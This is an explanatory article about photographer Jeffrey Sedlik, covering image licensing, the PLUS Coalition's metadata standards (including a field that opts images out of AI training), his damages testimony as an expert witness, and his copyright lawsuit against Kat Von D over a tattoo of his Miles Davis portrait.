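# Jeffrey Sedlik: photographer, image-licensing expert and president of the PLUS Coalition

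## Who is Jeffrey Sedlik, and how does a photographer earn money from licenses?

Jeffrey Sedlik is an American advertising photographer who teaches at ArtCenter College of Design in Pasadena, California. He is also president of the PLUS Coalition, a nonprofit that sets standards for identifying and licensing images, and works as an expert witness on image licensing. His best-known picture is a 1989 portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis holding a finger to his lips. In 2021 he sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D for copying it, and in May 2023 he told a US House subcommittee that training AI on unlicensed photographs is copyright infringement. Both disputes concern licensing, which is how photographers like him earn a living. They keep the copyright in a picture and grant licenses, or permissions, to use it in stated ways, usually for a fee.

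### Career

Most public information about Sedlik's career comes from Sedlik himself or from organizations he has belonged to. In his written testimony to Congress, *Jeff Sedlik Testifies in AI Hearing on APA's Behalf*, he said he had been a professional advertising photographer and filmmaker for 37 years, which puts his start at about 1986. His training is harder to confirm. *Mr. Jeff Sedlik, MFA*, an entry in Expert Institute's commercial directory of expert witnesses, lists a bachelor's degree in photography and imaging from ArtCenter and a master's from the Brooks Institute of Photography. ArtCenter's undated profile of him mentions no degree.

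The same ArtCenter profile lists 29 clients, including Nike, Sony, Disney, Ford, Toyota, Levi Strauss and Warner Bros., without dates or campaigns. Some of the work must be at least as old as the early 2000s, because the list includes GTE and Pacific Bell, telephone companies whose names went out of use soon after 2000. In the *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2021) that opened the tattoo lawsuit, Sedlik said that his jazz and blues portraits had appeared on dozens of album and magazine covers. He also claimed ten Awards of Excellence from the trade magazine *Communication Arts* and exhibitions in five American cities. The complaint describes him as "world-renowned," but it is his own pleading as the plaintiff.

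Sedlik was national president of American Photographic Artists (APA), a photographers' trade association. APA says its founders started it in 1981 as Advertising Photographers of America, to deal with insurance, copyright, licensing and contracts, and that it took its present name in 2010. Neither ArtCenter's profile of Sedlik nor his testimony dates his term, but the profile uses the older name, which may mean he served before the change.

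ArtCenter's profile says Sedlik has been a professor there for 20 years, but the page is undated, so the year he began is unclear. The directory listing calls him an adjunct professor. Sedlik's complaint describes him as a longtime faculty member who teaches technical, creative and business subjects, and says he also runs workshops on copyright and licensing at trade shows.

### Making the Miles Davis portrait

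Sedlik testified at the 2024 trial that he took the portrait for the cover of the jazz magazine *JAZZIZ* and intended from the start to license it for other uses, according to Courthouse News' *Kat Von D goes on trial in copyright case over Miles Davis tattoo*.

By his own account, Sedlik prepared by reading about Davis, listening to his records and watching interviews, and then turned his notes into sketches. Davis's representatives offered the back patio of his Malibu house and the beach behind it, both in bright sun, but Sedlik wanted deep shadows against black, so he designed an outdoor studio. He built a trial version in the parking lot of his downtown Los Angeles studio, adjusted it until the light was right, took it apart and drove it to Malibu in a rental truck.

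The roof was a sheet of white sailcloth, 20 feet on each side, in a metal frame. The sun was too strong for it, so Sedlik covered the sheet with black fabric, leaving one small opening near the center that let light fall from directly above Davis's head. Black cloth hung behind Davis and at the sides, and more covered the ground to stop sunlight from bouncing upward. Black panels to the left and right of the stool controlled how the highlights on his face shaded into darkness, while white reflectors behind the camera put small points of light in his eyes. The makeup artist oiled his skin so it would shine where the light struck. Sedlik chose the clothes and jewelry from Davis's closet and set the lens at exactly Davis's eye level.

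The raised finger stood for silence. Sedlik told the jury that he wanted to convey the quiet in Davis's music, including the spaces Davis left between notes. He arranged the other fingers in a cascade to suggest a run of notes. He has also described the gesture as a tribute to the mute Davis used on his trumpet and to the album *In a Silent Way*. Afterward, in the darkroom, he lightened some areas of the print and darkened others.

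Sedlik had a legal reason to describe all this in such detail. Copyright covers the photographer's original expression, not Davis's face or the bare idea of a man asking for quiet, and each choice of lighting, angle and pose helps to show that the photograph contains such expression. Still, a neutral summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), an appeals court opinion in the tattoo case, agrees with the outline of his account. It describes how he adjusted Davis's fingers and hair, selected the wardrobe, directed the expression and made decisions about lighting and lens. That opinion no longer has legal force, because an order by Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, vacated it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

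The session also matches what Sedlik told Congress about his habits. In the hearing transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), a congressman asks how long a single work takes to make. Sedlik called himself "very controlling" and said he begins with free association, moves to thumbnail sketches and successive refinements, runs tests, sets everything up and tests again, over weeks, months or "even more than a year." He said a photojournalist makes the same kinds of decisions in an instant, drawing on a lifetime's experience. He makes larger claims in his sales text for the portrait, but that text is advertising and so less reliable than the testimony. He wrote it for a print on sale at the online marketplace Saatchi Art, and Inside Imaging, an Australian photography site, quoted it. In it, Sedlik claims years of preparation and hundreds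 of concepts, and says that this one was Davis's favorite.

*JAZZIZ* published the picture in August 1989. The Daily Journal's *Photographer claims tattoo artist Kat Von D robbed his work* reports that it appeared on the cover. *Life* magazine later included it in its annual "Pictures of the Year" issue, and Sedlik registered the copyright on July 6, 1994. In the United States, copyright arises when a photographer makes the picture, but the owner of an American work must normally register it before suing for infringement.

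### What a license sells

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives the copyright owner exclusive rights. For a photograph, the important ones are the rights to copy it, distribute copies, display it in public and adapt it into a derivative work, meaning a new work based on the photograph, such as a painting. Anyone else needs a license to do these things, unless an exception in the law applies.

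A license can cover a small part of those rights, and the owner can sell licenses for the rest to other people. Sedlik explained the trade in a May 2018 expert report, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* to the Supreme Court case between the Andy Warhol Foundation and the photographer Lynn Goldsmith. Clients either commission a new picture, called an assignment photograph, or choose an existing one, called a stock photograph. Even with a commission, the photographer typically keeps the copyright and grants the client limited use, then licenses the picture again, to that client or to others. Under some contracts, however, the client buys the copyright outright, or the parties agree to treat the picture as a "work made for hire," in which case the client owns it from the moment of creation.

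Stock pictures are licensed under several pricing systems. With a royalty-free license, the buyer pays a single fee based on the size of the image file, owes no further royalties, and can use the picture for nearly any purpose, anywhere, forever. Microstock is a cheaper version that includes pictures by amateurs as well as professionals. Subscriptions let a client download a set number of pictures per day, month or year. The rights-managed license is an older system, and it best shows what Sedlik is defending. Its fee depends on the use: the medium, the size and number of reproductions, where the picture appears, the territory, the duration and whether the buyer wants exclusivity.

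Take the Davis portrait and three imaginary buyers. All the fees below are invented, to show how the terms move the price.

| Buyer | Use | Quantity and territory | Duration | Exclusive? | Invented fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz festival | Poster, 24 by 36 inches | 2,000 copies, California | 3 months | No | $1,500 |
| Book publisher | Front cover of a biography | 10,000 copies, North America | 5 years | No | $1,200 |
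| Headphone maker | Full-page magazine ads and web ads | United States | 1 year | Yes, among audio brands | $25,000 |

The photographer takes in $27,700 and still owns the copyright. If the festival wants the poster again next summer, it pays again. The headphone maker pays the most, partly because its ads reach the most people and partly because the photographer must turn away every other audio brand for a year. The headphone maker would also have to deal with Davis's estate, because a copyright license covers the photograph but not the commercial use of a famous person's face. Had the photographer sold the same picture royalty-free, each buyer might have paid a small fee once, and he could no longer have promised anyone exclusivity.

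Some prices for the portrait are public. The Saatchi Art print was offered at $13,750, but buying it doesn't include the right to put the image on a T-shirt. Sedlik testified that he had licensed the image for neckties, and that one painter's license could be worth as much as $100,000. For a tattoo, he once named a fee of $5,000. According to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit clears celebrity tattoo artist over Miles Davis ink*, he tracked down a tattoo artist in 2014 who had used the portrait without asking, then waived the fee and licensed the existing tattoo for free because the man apologized.

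In the 2018 report, Sedlik wrote that the first payment for a picture is often too small to justify making new ones, so photographers depend on licensing the same work for decades. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so heirs can license the work too. Demand can jump when the subject dies or is caught in a scandal, and an owner may hold a picture back to protect its value. At the 2023 hearing, Sedlik said that many photographers make as little as $20,000 to $40,000 a year, but acknowledged that he had no statistics on the average.

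### Artist reference and fair use

The painter's deal was an artist reference license, which lets an artist use a photograph as the visual basis for a new work. In his written testimony, Sedlik called such licenses a long-standing tradition in the photography industry. A painter needs permission to reproduce the photographer's protected expression, such as the particular arrangement of light, pose and framing. Consulting the portrait to learn the shape of Davis's jaw requires no license, because that shape is a fact and anyone may use facts.

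Even then the artist may have a defense. Fair use allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, and US courts decide it case by case on four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
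4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, and there is no set number that a defendant must win. Sedlik stresses that fair use is "an affirmative defense, not a right." He is correct that the defendant has to raise and prove it. But under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, a fair use is not an infringement, so a person who meets the test owes the owner no fee.

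A photographer's licensing history becomes evidence under the fourth fair use factor. A painter who copies the Davis portrait without paying competes with a license that Sedlik has sold. His 2018 report went further, arguing that a photograph's past sales are a misleading guide to its future because the owner may enter a new market at any time during the life of the copyright. The argument has some merit, since nobody in 1989 was selling pictures for use on websites. But without a limit, it would turn every unlicensed use into a lost sale and decide the fourth factor for the owner in every case. Courts therefore usually ask whether a market is traditional, or at least likely to develop. Sedlik could point to licenses he had sold for paintings and neckties, but the Ninth Circuit noted that he had issued only one for tattoos.

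## What is the PLUS Coalition, and what does Sedlik do as an expert witness?

Licensing of the kind Sedlik practices requires that buyer and seller mean the same thing by the terms they use, and that a buyer can find the owner. Digital files made both harder. One client might take "a year of web use" to mean a single page on a company site, while another might assume it included banner ads and every foreign version of the site. A file that went from photographer to agency to designer to printer could easily lose the photographer's name. PLUS, short for Picture Licensing Universal System, is an attempt to solve both problems with shared definitions and with codes embedded in the image file.

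### Who runs PLUS

Sedlik, the PLUS Coalition's president, founded it with Jeffrey Burke and Jane Kinne. The coalition has existed since at least January 2004, when Kinne began the earliest term on its list of directors.

Each industry that creates, distributes, uses or preserves images has one seat on the board, held by someone from a trade organization rather than a company. In *Eugene Mopsik to Represent APA and Visual Creators on PLUS Coalition Board* (2015), American Photographic Artists said that Mopsik would represent the association and "all visual creators," so photographers share their seat with illustrators and other artists. This limits the influence of Sedlik's own profession. The limit was probably necessary, because picture buyers would have had little reason to adopt a standard written only by sellers. The PLUS Coalition's advisory council also includes trade groups for advertising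 agencies and book publishers, whose members buy a lot of pictures.

The PLUS Coalition gets part of its money from sustaining members. It lists Adobe and three photographers' associations, including the one Sedlik used to lead, among its biggest supporters. Amazon Web Services has granted it technology services.

### From license to lookup

PLUS has four main tools. The free public glossary defines licensing terms. The Media Matrix sorts the places a picture can appear into categories, each with its own code. The License Data Format is a standard for writing a license into an image file as rights metadata, which is information about who owns the image and how others may use it. The registry is a planned public database for finding an image's owner.

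The imaginary headphone maker wants the Miles Davis portrait for a year of American magazine and web ads. Its advertising agency negotiates with the photographer, and the two sides use the glossary to agree on what a full-page ad means. They then pick the matching codes from the Media Matrix, and the photographer's software writes the terms into the file. The PLUS Coalition's technical specification separates the licensee (here the agency) from the end user (the headphone maker) because some licenses allow only a named party to use the picture. Other fields hold the media code, the start and end dates and any limits on territory. A designer who opens the file two years later can see that the license has expired without finding the contract.

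This works only while the information stays in the file. Some websites and programs strip metadata when they resize or convert a picture, and a screenshot carries none of it. Sedlik has asked Congress to address the stripping of metadata. PLUS designed the registry for pictures that have lost this information. Someone with a copy of the portrait that has no metadata would submit it, image recognition would find the matching entry, and the entry would lead to the photographer.

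That lookup may not work yet. Artists can list their contact details, but in an undated description the PLUS Coalition says that they may upload works for the public to search "soon." Elsewhere on its site, it describes the registry as if it were already identifying images. According to the PLUS Coalition's news page, Sedlik and Mopsik briefed senior staff at the US Copyright Office on the project's progress, and a Stanford feasibility study requested by the office recommended PLUS. But a registry needs a great many pictures to be useful. If it holds only a small share of the world's photographs, a user who finds no match learns very little and can't conclude that the picture is free to use.

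The embedded data has spread further, at least in its simplest form. PLUS says that Google uses some of its fields for the "Licensable" badge on pictures in search results. The full license record takes photographers more work to complete. Photographer's Toolbox, a software vendor, offers a plug-in that adds PLUS data to Adobe's photo program Lightroom, but it is hard to tell how many people fill in every field.

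### The AI permission field

In 2023 PLUS added a field called "Data Mining," which lets an owner state whether others may use a picture to train AI. PLUS worked with the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organizations. In a slide presentation that May, IPTC (2023) explained that the list of choices had to be short or people wouldn't use it, and that both humans and machines had to be able to read it. PLUS released a draft for public comment, which IPTC's *PLUS publishes draft standard for image data mining restrictions* announced. IPTC's members approved the field as part of their own photo standard on October 4, 2023, according to IPTC's *Exclude images from generative AI*.

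An owner can allow data mining, prohibit it outright, or leave the question unspecified. An owner can also prohibit only AI and machine-learning training, or only the training of generative AI. Camera Bits' *Now in Photo Mechanic* lists these choices and three more that prohibit mining but refer to further terms written elsewhere. *Block AI from using individual images*, a guide from the image-tracking company Pixsy, includes a ban that exempts search engines. The exemption matters to photographers who want clients to find their work through Google but don't want an AI company to train on it.

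Setting the field is easy with the right software. Photo Mechanic, a program popular with press photographers, offers it as a drop-down menu. ExifTool, a free metadata editor, has supported it since September 2023, and IPTC says the same command works on video. Adobe was slower, although it is one of PLUS's main supporters. In September 2024 users were still asking Adobe for the field on its forum, in *Add support for IPTC PLUS Coalition Generative AI/ML training metadata*, and one of them, Stephen Marsh, wrote a Photoshop script to add it.

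To obey the field, an AI company's software has to open the file, look for the field and leave the picture out of the training data, and nothing in the file can force it to. It is unclear how many AI developers check. The legal effect is also uncertain, since PLUS warns that local law may overrule the owner's choice, for instance by permitting data mining for research. PLUS also says that leaving the field empty doesn't give permission.

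Sedlik has promoted the field among the engineers who write internet standards, co-writing *IPTC and PLUS* with Quinn, Steidl and others for an Internet Architecture Board workshop on AI control. IPTC's advice to publishers, which the picture-agency association CEPIC reported in *IPTC publishes best practice guidance on generative AI opt-out for publishers*, treats the field as one of several measures. Others, such as a small text file containing the line "datatrainingallowed=no", cover a whole website but not copies of the photographs on other people's sites. The embedded field stays with each copy of the file until someone strips it.

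### Putting a price on infringement

Lawyers hire Sedlik for the same knowledge of license terms. A copyright owner who wins in court can recover actual damages, and one measure of them is the license fee a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. Since no such negotiation took place, an expert has to estimate the fee. If the judge finds the expert's method reliable enough, the jury hears the estimate and decides whether to believe it.

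Sedlik's biggest success came in a case about photographs of stem cells. Andrew Leonard takes pictures with electron microscopes, and Stemtech, a company that sells nutritional supplements, used two of them without permission in its marketing. Sedlik was Leonard's damages expert at the trial in 2013. Judge Shwartz (2016), in *Leonard v. Stemtech International Inc*, set out his calculation in an opinion for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court:

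1. Sedlik asked four stock agencies, two of the largest and two that specialize in science, what they would charge for microscope photographs in comparable uses. From their quotes he got a fee of between $1,277.10 and $2,569.46 per use.
2. He applied an average fee to the 92 infringing uses and reached a base of $215,767.65, or about $2,345 each.
3. He judged that pictures of stem cells were scarce at the time, and that this made them worth three to five times the base.
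4. He added a multiplier of 3.75 to 8.75 for exclusivity, on the theory that Stemtech had used the pictures so widely that other clients would no longer pay much for them.

The result ranged from $1,456,431.71 to $2,966,805.33. Those totals are possible only if Sedlik added the two multipliers, making 6.75 to 13.75 times the base. If he had multiplied them, the range would have been about $2.4 million to $9.4 million. The jury awarded $1.6 million.

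Stemtech said that Leonard had lost $1,804 at most, and it had a good deal of evidence for this. In 2006 Leonard had quoted Stemtech $950 to run one of the pictures twice in its magazine and $300 for a year on the magazine's website. The trial judge in *Leonard v. Stemtech Health Sciences, Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, noted that the two pictures had earned no more than $16,000 in 15 years of licensing through Leonard's agency. Stemtech also objected that Sedlik had relied on Leonard's lawyer for the list of uses, hadn't priced each use separately, and had used multipliers that amounted to a punishment. Actual damages are meant to compensate the owner and can't include a penalty.

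The Third Circuit rejected all of this. It held that an expert may estimate the market price without relying on the owner's past fees, and that it was the jury's job to weigh complaints about which pictures and uses Sedlik had compared. It agreed that a multiplier can't punish a defendant, but found that Sedlik had used one to complete his estimate of market value, because the agencies' quotes didn't reflect scarcity or exclusivity. The court left the $1.6 million in place and told the trial judge to add interest.

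Neither court seemed comfortable with the amount. The trial judge called it "excessive and surprising" and thought another reasonable jury might have awarded a tenth or a hundredth as much. Shwartz called it "quite high, and perhaps surprising." The award stood because Stemtech called no damages expert and never cross-examined Sedlik about the multipliers, so the jury had no competing method to consider. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the calculation was right, though it is good authority for letting a jury hear this kind of calculation.

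Sedlik had also once testified on the other side of the question, as an expert for the defense in *Straus v. DVC Worldwide, Inc* (2007). A photographer wanted ten times his actual damages for the use of his portrait of the golfer Arnold Palmer. Sedlik said that multipliers apply only when the parties have written them into a license, and "are not used to determine the fair market value." Judge Rosenthal rejected the tenfold claim. Sedlik later answered that he opposes multipliers that punish unauthorized use but accepts those that adjust for what a picture is worth. The distinction is real, and the Third Circuit drew it too, but his 2007 wording was broad enough to cover both kinds.

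### When courts limit his testimony

Other judges have let him use the method over objections. In *D'Pergo Custom Guitars, Inc. v. Sweetwater Sound, Inc.* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a guitar maker sued a retailer that had kept the maker's photograph of guitar necks in an online buying guide for about 12 years. Sedlik applied one multiplier for scarcity and another for competitive use, reasoning that an owner would charge a direct competitor more. Sweetwater replied that the picture was scarce only on the assumption that a buyer needed exactly that picture, and that Sedlik had identified nobody who had ever paid to license it. The court left these points to cross-examination and Sweetwater's own expert, and refused to exclude any of Sedlik's opinion. It cited *Under a Foot Plant*, a 2017 decision from Maryland that had accepted similar testimony from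 him.

Four years after that decision, another judge in Maryland stopped him from giving his total estimate of a loss. The photographer Brittney Gobble had taken pictures of Lykoi cats, a new breed that looks a little like a werewolf. Sinclair Broadcast Group published them on the websites of dozens of television stations, and Gobble's company sued. Sedlik collected quotes for three ordinary cat photographs and arrived at $589.73 for a one-year license. He counted a separate license for each picture on each station's site, 2,729 in all, and added a fee for each further year. This made 10,534 yearly fees, or $6,212,215.82. He then multiplied that by three to five for scarcity and put the loss at between $18.6 million and $31.1 million.

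Judge Gallagher (2021), in *Brittney Gobble Photography, LLC v. Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc*, wrote that the figure "defies common sense." Gobble had often let people use the pictures for free, and an agency had earned her $306.03 from them in about 15 months. Like the Third Circuit, Gallagher held that Sedlik didn't have to start from that history. But she objected that no media company would buy thousands of separate licenses at full price when it could negotiate one deal for all its stations, and that it would drop the article at that price.

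She found the scarcity multiplier no better supported. Gobble's lawyers had told Sedlik to assume that the pictures were scarce, and his report didn't explain why scarcity should multiply the price by three or five. He later pointed out that a search of Getty Images, a large stock agency, found 17 Lykoi pictures and more than 400,000 of cats in general. Gallagher noted that this showed a small supply but didn't show demand. Leonard's case had included evidence of demand, including testimony from Stemtech's own chief scientist that the pictures were "extremely valuable."

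Gallagher also barred Sedlik from telling the jury that Sinclair had infringed Gobble's copyright or had done so willfully, because those were legal conclusions. But she had "no doubt" about his qualifications and let him testify about how photographers license pictures and how he had priced a single license. A Tennessee court had already accepted his multipliers in Gobble's separate suit against WENN, the news agency that supplied the pictures to Sinclair, and awarded her $5,754,941.88. That was a default judgment, entered because WENN did not contest the case.

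The multiplication is the weakest part of the method. Agency quotes are real prices, though lawyers can dispute which pictures are comparable. The multipliers depend much more on Sedlik's judgment, and they account for most of the total. In Leonard's case, even the low end of Sedlik's range was almost seven times the amount supported by the quotes alone.

Sedlik has also given evidence on what licenses mean. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* as an artist reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Sedlik classified the deal as a rights-managed stock license in his 2018 report, which is in the *Joint Appendix*. When the dispute between Goldsmith and the Warhol Foundation reached the Supreme Court, he supported her in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Jeffrey Sedlik* (2022), and she won in 2023. In *What the Warhol Court Got Wrong*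 (2024), the law professors Silbey and Subotnik argue that the court confused using a picture as an artist reference with making a derivative work. Their objection also bears on Sedlik's account of the trade, since the law doesn't necessarily require every artist to buy a reference license just because some do.

In the tattoo lawsuit, the trial court excluded some of Sedlik's own testimony, and he challenged that ruling on appeal in the *Sedlik Opening Brief* (2024).

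## What happened when Sedlik sued over a tattoo of his Miles Davis portrait?

Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, is a tattoo artist who has appeared on the reality shows *Miami Ink* and *LA Ink* and opened her own shop, High Voltage Tattoo. She stopped charging for tattoos in 2012 and has since given them as gifts. In 2017 she offered one to a friend, Blake Farmer, who played the trumpet and told her how much Miles Davis meant to him. Farmer sent her assistant a file of Sedlik's portrait to work from. He later testified that he liked how simple the portrait was, and that most other pictures showed Davis playing the trumpet, which he didn't think would suit an arm.

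### From photograph to skin

The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion describes how Von D made the tattoo over two sessions. She laid tracing paper over the portrait and sketched the areas she would follow. A thermal-fax machine turned the sketch into a stencil, which she applied to Farmer's arm. She then inked a kind of contour map and shaded it by hand, with the photograph hanging beside her. Freehand shading made up 99 percent of the finished tattoo.

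She also publicized the work on social media. Four of the pictures, which the courts call the Process Images, show her tattooing Farmer with Sedlik's whole photograph in the background. Her shop wrote in a post that the tattoo was "100% exactly the same as the reference." Sedlik contacted her agent, got no response, and in 2021 sued her and the shop in federal court in Los Angeles. His claim covered the tattoo, the sketch, the Process Images and four other posts.

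### What Sedlik had to prove

Sedlik owned a valid copyright, and Von D didn't deny copying from the photograph. Sedlik still had to prove substantial similarity, the degree of likeness in protected expression that makes copying unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires plaintiffs to pass two tests for this.

The extrinsic test is objective. The judge or jury filters out everything in the original that copyright doesn't protect, then compares what is left with the later work. Experts can help, and a judge can sometimes decide this test without a trial. The intrinsic test asks whether an ordinary, reasonable person would find the works substantially similar in "total concept and feel." The jury decides this test, and experts may not testify about it.

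The trial evidence allows a fairly close comparison of the two works:

| Feature | What the tattoo kept | What Von D changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | The finger at the lips and the arrangement of the other fingers | Left out part of the wrist |
| Light | The shadows and highlights on the face and hand | Added shading, highlights and texture |
| Hair | Dark waves around the face | Altered the waves and highlights to suggest movement, and left room for more tattoos |
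| Background | Nothing | Left out the black |

She also omitted Davis's clothing and Sedlik's reflection in his eyes. The angle and the facial expression stayed the same.

The extrinsic test first excludes Davis's face and the bare idea of the gesture, which copyright doesn't protect. Lighting and camera angle aren't protected individually either, but in *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects a photographer's selection and arrangement of such elements. Sedlik had a strong case on that standard because the tattoo reproduces his arrangement of fingers, expression, light and viewpoint. The biggest difference is that the tattoo omits the background, but leaving out part of a picture doesn't excuse copying the rest.

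The result of the intrinsic test is harder to predict. One juror might see the same quiet, brooding face in both works. Another might see a still figure against a black background in the photograph and a head with swirling hair on someone's arm in the tattoo. Von D testified that she wanted the hair to create "visual noise" and a sense of movement. Sedlik argued on appeal that all the works shared a mood of "melancholy, moodiness, and movement." Jurors would not have to explain which of these impressions came from something Sedlik owned.

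Sedlik's best argument was that Von D had set out to match his photograph and succeeded. She admitted at trial that the main features were "very similar." Three other tattoo artists supported him in a friend-of-the-court brief that attributed every difference between the two works to the medium. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit weighs tattoo copyright dispute between Kat Von D and photographer* quotes their lawyer as saying that "if this tattoo is not copyright infringement, then no tattoo is."

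Von D's best argument was that the fact of copying doesn't guarantee a legal conclusion of infringement. The filtering left a limited set of artistic choices, some of which she had reworked by hand. Whether she had changed enough was a matter of judgment, and she could say that the jury had decided it.

### The jury's two findings

Sedlik first sought summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Judge Dale Fischer denied his request in May 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *Miles Davis Tattoo Case Turns on Jury Copyright Roles* (2025), she found that Sedlik hadn't set out the specific similarities and that a jury could decide for either side on the overall look and feel.

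Fischer also refused to rule for Von D on fair use before trial. She found factual disputes about whether the tattoo had a new purpose or character, whether it was commercial and whether it harmed Sedlik's market. She left open whether there was a market for tattoo licenses that Sedlik could lose. His only tattoo license, which he granted retroactively and for free to the artist Bryan Vanegas, helped show that he expected tattoo artists to ask permission but was weak evidence that they would pay.

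At the trial in January 2024, jurors heard from Sedlik, Von D, one of her employees and Vanegas, and examined the tattoo on Farmer's arm. After the defense presented its case, Von D conceded that the four Process Images were substantially similar to the photograph, because they contained it.

The jury cleared her of all the claims. It found that the tattoo, the sketch and the four other posts didn't infringe because they were not substantially similar to the portrait. It found that the Process Images, which did reproduce the portrait, were fair use.

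The jury also found that some of the works it had judged dissimilar were fair use. The appeals panel treated those findings as unnecessary, since a work that doesn't infringe needs no fair-use defense. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that tattooing someone else's photograph is fair use.

The verdict's lack of detail also caused trouble later. William Patry, the copyright scholar who argued Sedlik's appeal, said the jury had answered only yes or no on similarity, without saying which of the two tests Sedlik had failed. He was speaking on *Major Change in Copyright Law?*, an episode of Law, disrupted, a podcast by the head of his law firm.

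Sedlik asked Fischer to override the verdict. She declined, because the intrinsic test depends on an ordinary person's view and judges should be reluctant to replace it with their own. He argued that the defense had offered no evidence that the works differed in concept and feel, but she answered that jurors needed only the works themselves. On the extrinsic test, she inferred that the jury had found Von D copied only unprotected elements.

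### Why the panel let the verdict stand

Three judges heard the appeal on July 14, 2025, and two of them were uneasy about the verdict. Judge Kim Wardlaw said she was "struggling" to understand it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win* (2025). She saw the tattoo as the same photograph in a different medium. Judge Anthony Johnstone asked Patry whether the verdict was "essentially beyond our review."

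The panel affirmed the judgment on January 2, 2026, for two reasons. First, a party generally can't appeal a refusal of summary judgment after a full trial, because the trial record replaces the earlier one. The exception for purely legal questions didn't apply because Fischer had relied on disputed facts.

Second, Sedlik could overturn the verdict only if the evidence allowed just one reasonable conclusion, in his favor, on both tests. The panel would not second-guess the jury on the intrinsic test, and because Sedlik would lose if he failed either test, it did not decide whether the tattoo met the extrinsic test.

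Sedlik had tried to get around this by citing *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters*, a 2017 case in which the works were so alike that the Ninth Circuit upheld a judge's pretrial ruling of infringement. The panel replied that in Sedlik's case a jury had already reached a verdict. Reversing it, the panel said, would replace the jurors' impression with the judges' own.

The panel addressed fair use in a separate, unpublished memorandum, which left the verdict on the Process Images in place. The podcast's written introduction wrongly presents fair use as the ground for affirming the whole judgment, when the tattoo claim failed for lack of similarity.

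### Two judges against the intrinsic test

Wardlaw and Johnstone agreed that existing law required this result, but each wrote a concurrence criticizing that law and joined the other's. The third judge, Salvador Mendoza, joined neither concurrence.

Wardlaw first objects to the words "total concept and feel." Under the Copyright Act, copyright never protects a concept, yet the test requires jurors to compare concepts. "Feel" is vague, and it can come from things the plaintiff doesn't own, such as Davis's face. The jury in Sedlik's case heard an instruction that copyright doesn't protect ideas or concepts, then another to compare the total concept.

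She also argued that the test is hard to reconcile with *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a Supreme Court case about the copying of a telephone directory. The justices separated the parts that could be original, such as the selection and arrangement of listings, from the names and numbers, without asking how the two directories felt to an ordinary reader. Wardlaw thought an ordinary person's impression especially unreliable when the works are in different media, because someone who knows neither photography nor tattooing may miss what the tattoo artist took. She would still filter out the unprotected parts of a work but would drop the question about concept and feel.

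Johnstone traced how the test had changed. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit considered greeting cards whose phrases were too common to protect individually. It found infringement because the copied cards matched the originals' combination of words, art and layout, which it called the "total concept and feel." In 1977 the court created its two tests in a case about McDonald's and the children's show *H.R. Pufnstuf*. At first, the extrinsic test compared ideas, and the intrinsic test compared how the works expressed them.

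Later decisions moved more of the expression, including mood and the arrangement of elements, into the extrinsic test. By 1990 the court admitted that the intrinsic test was "virtually devoid of analysis." A phrase that had once helped plaintiffs protect a whole work had come to mean little more than a juror's impression. Johnstone wrote that "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings."

He then explained why this hurts plaintiffs more than defendants. A defendant can win before trial by showing that the works fail the extrinsic test. A plaintiff has to pass both tests, and since judges almost never decide the intrinsic test themselves, nearly every plaintiff needs a trial to win. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which backed Sedlik, warned that the cost could stop copyright owners from enforcing their rights even in clear cases.

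The imbalance continues on appeal. If a jury wrongly finds infringement, the defendant can appeal on the extrinsic test and ask the judges to filter out the unprotected elements. The singer Katy Perry kept her win this way in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022), after a judge had thrown out a verdict against her. A plaintiff who wrongly loses before a jury has to overcome the intrinsic test, with no reasoning for the judges to examine. Johnstone said that the Ninth Circuit had never reversed a jury's no-infringement verdict under that test.

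This procedural argument is the strongest part of the concurrences. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tattoo, and it concerns a kind of error that the court can correct for only one side.

Both judges' view that the tattoo infringed Sedlik's copyright is less secure, though still persuasive. Johnstone twice quoted the shop's boast that the tattoo was "100% exactly the same", but a perfect copy of the portrait would include Davis's face and gesture, which Sedlik doesn't own. Johnstone's list of the choices Sedlik made is better evidence. The judges also assume that the intrinsic test decided the case, although the verdict doesn't show that. If Fischer's inference was right, the jury would have rejected the claim under the extrinsic test alone, so abolishing the intrinsic test wouldn't have changed the verdict, but it would have let the appeals court review it.

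### The case for leaving it to jurors

Jessica Silbey, the law professor who has criticized the Warhol ruling, joined a brief supporting Von D. Before the panel hearing, she told Bloomberg Law that a verdict is a "very precious thing" and that it would be "hubris" for appeals judges to think they knew better. In her view, copyright law is about ordinary observers and is meant to reflect ordinary ideas of right and wrong. She also pointed to the trade's customs, in which tattoo artists regularly pay for ready-made designs but also work from pictures that customers bring in.

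Michael Madison of the University of Pittsburgh suggested that photographers and tattoo artists see the world differently, and that this jury's view was closer to the tattoo artists'. That may explain the verdict, but it is an awkward defense of it, because jurors who shared the photographers' outlook could have reached the opposite result on the same evidence. Johnstone had complained about this unpredictability.

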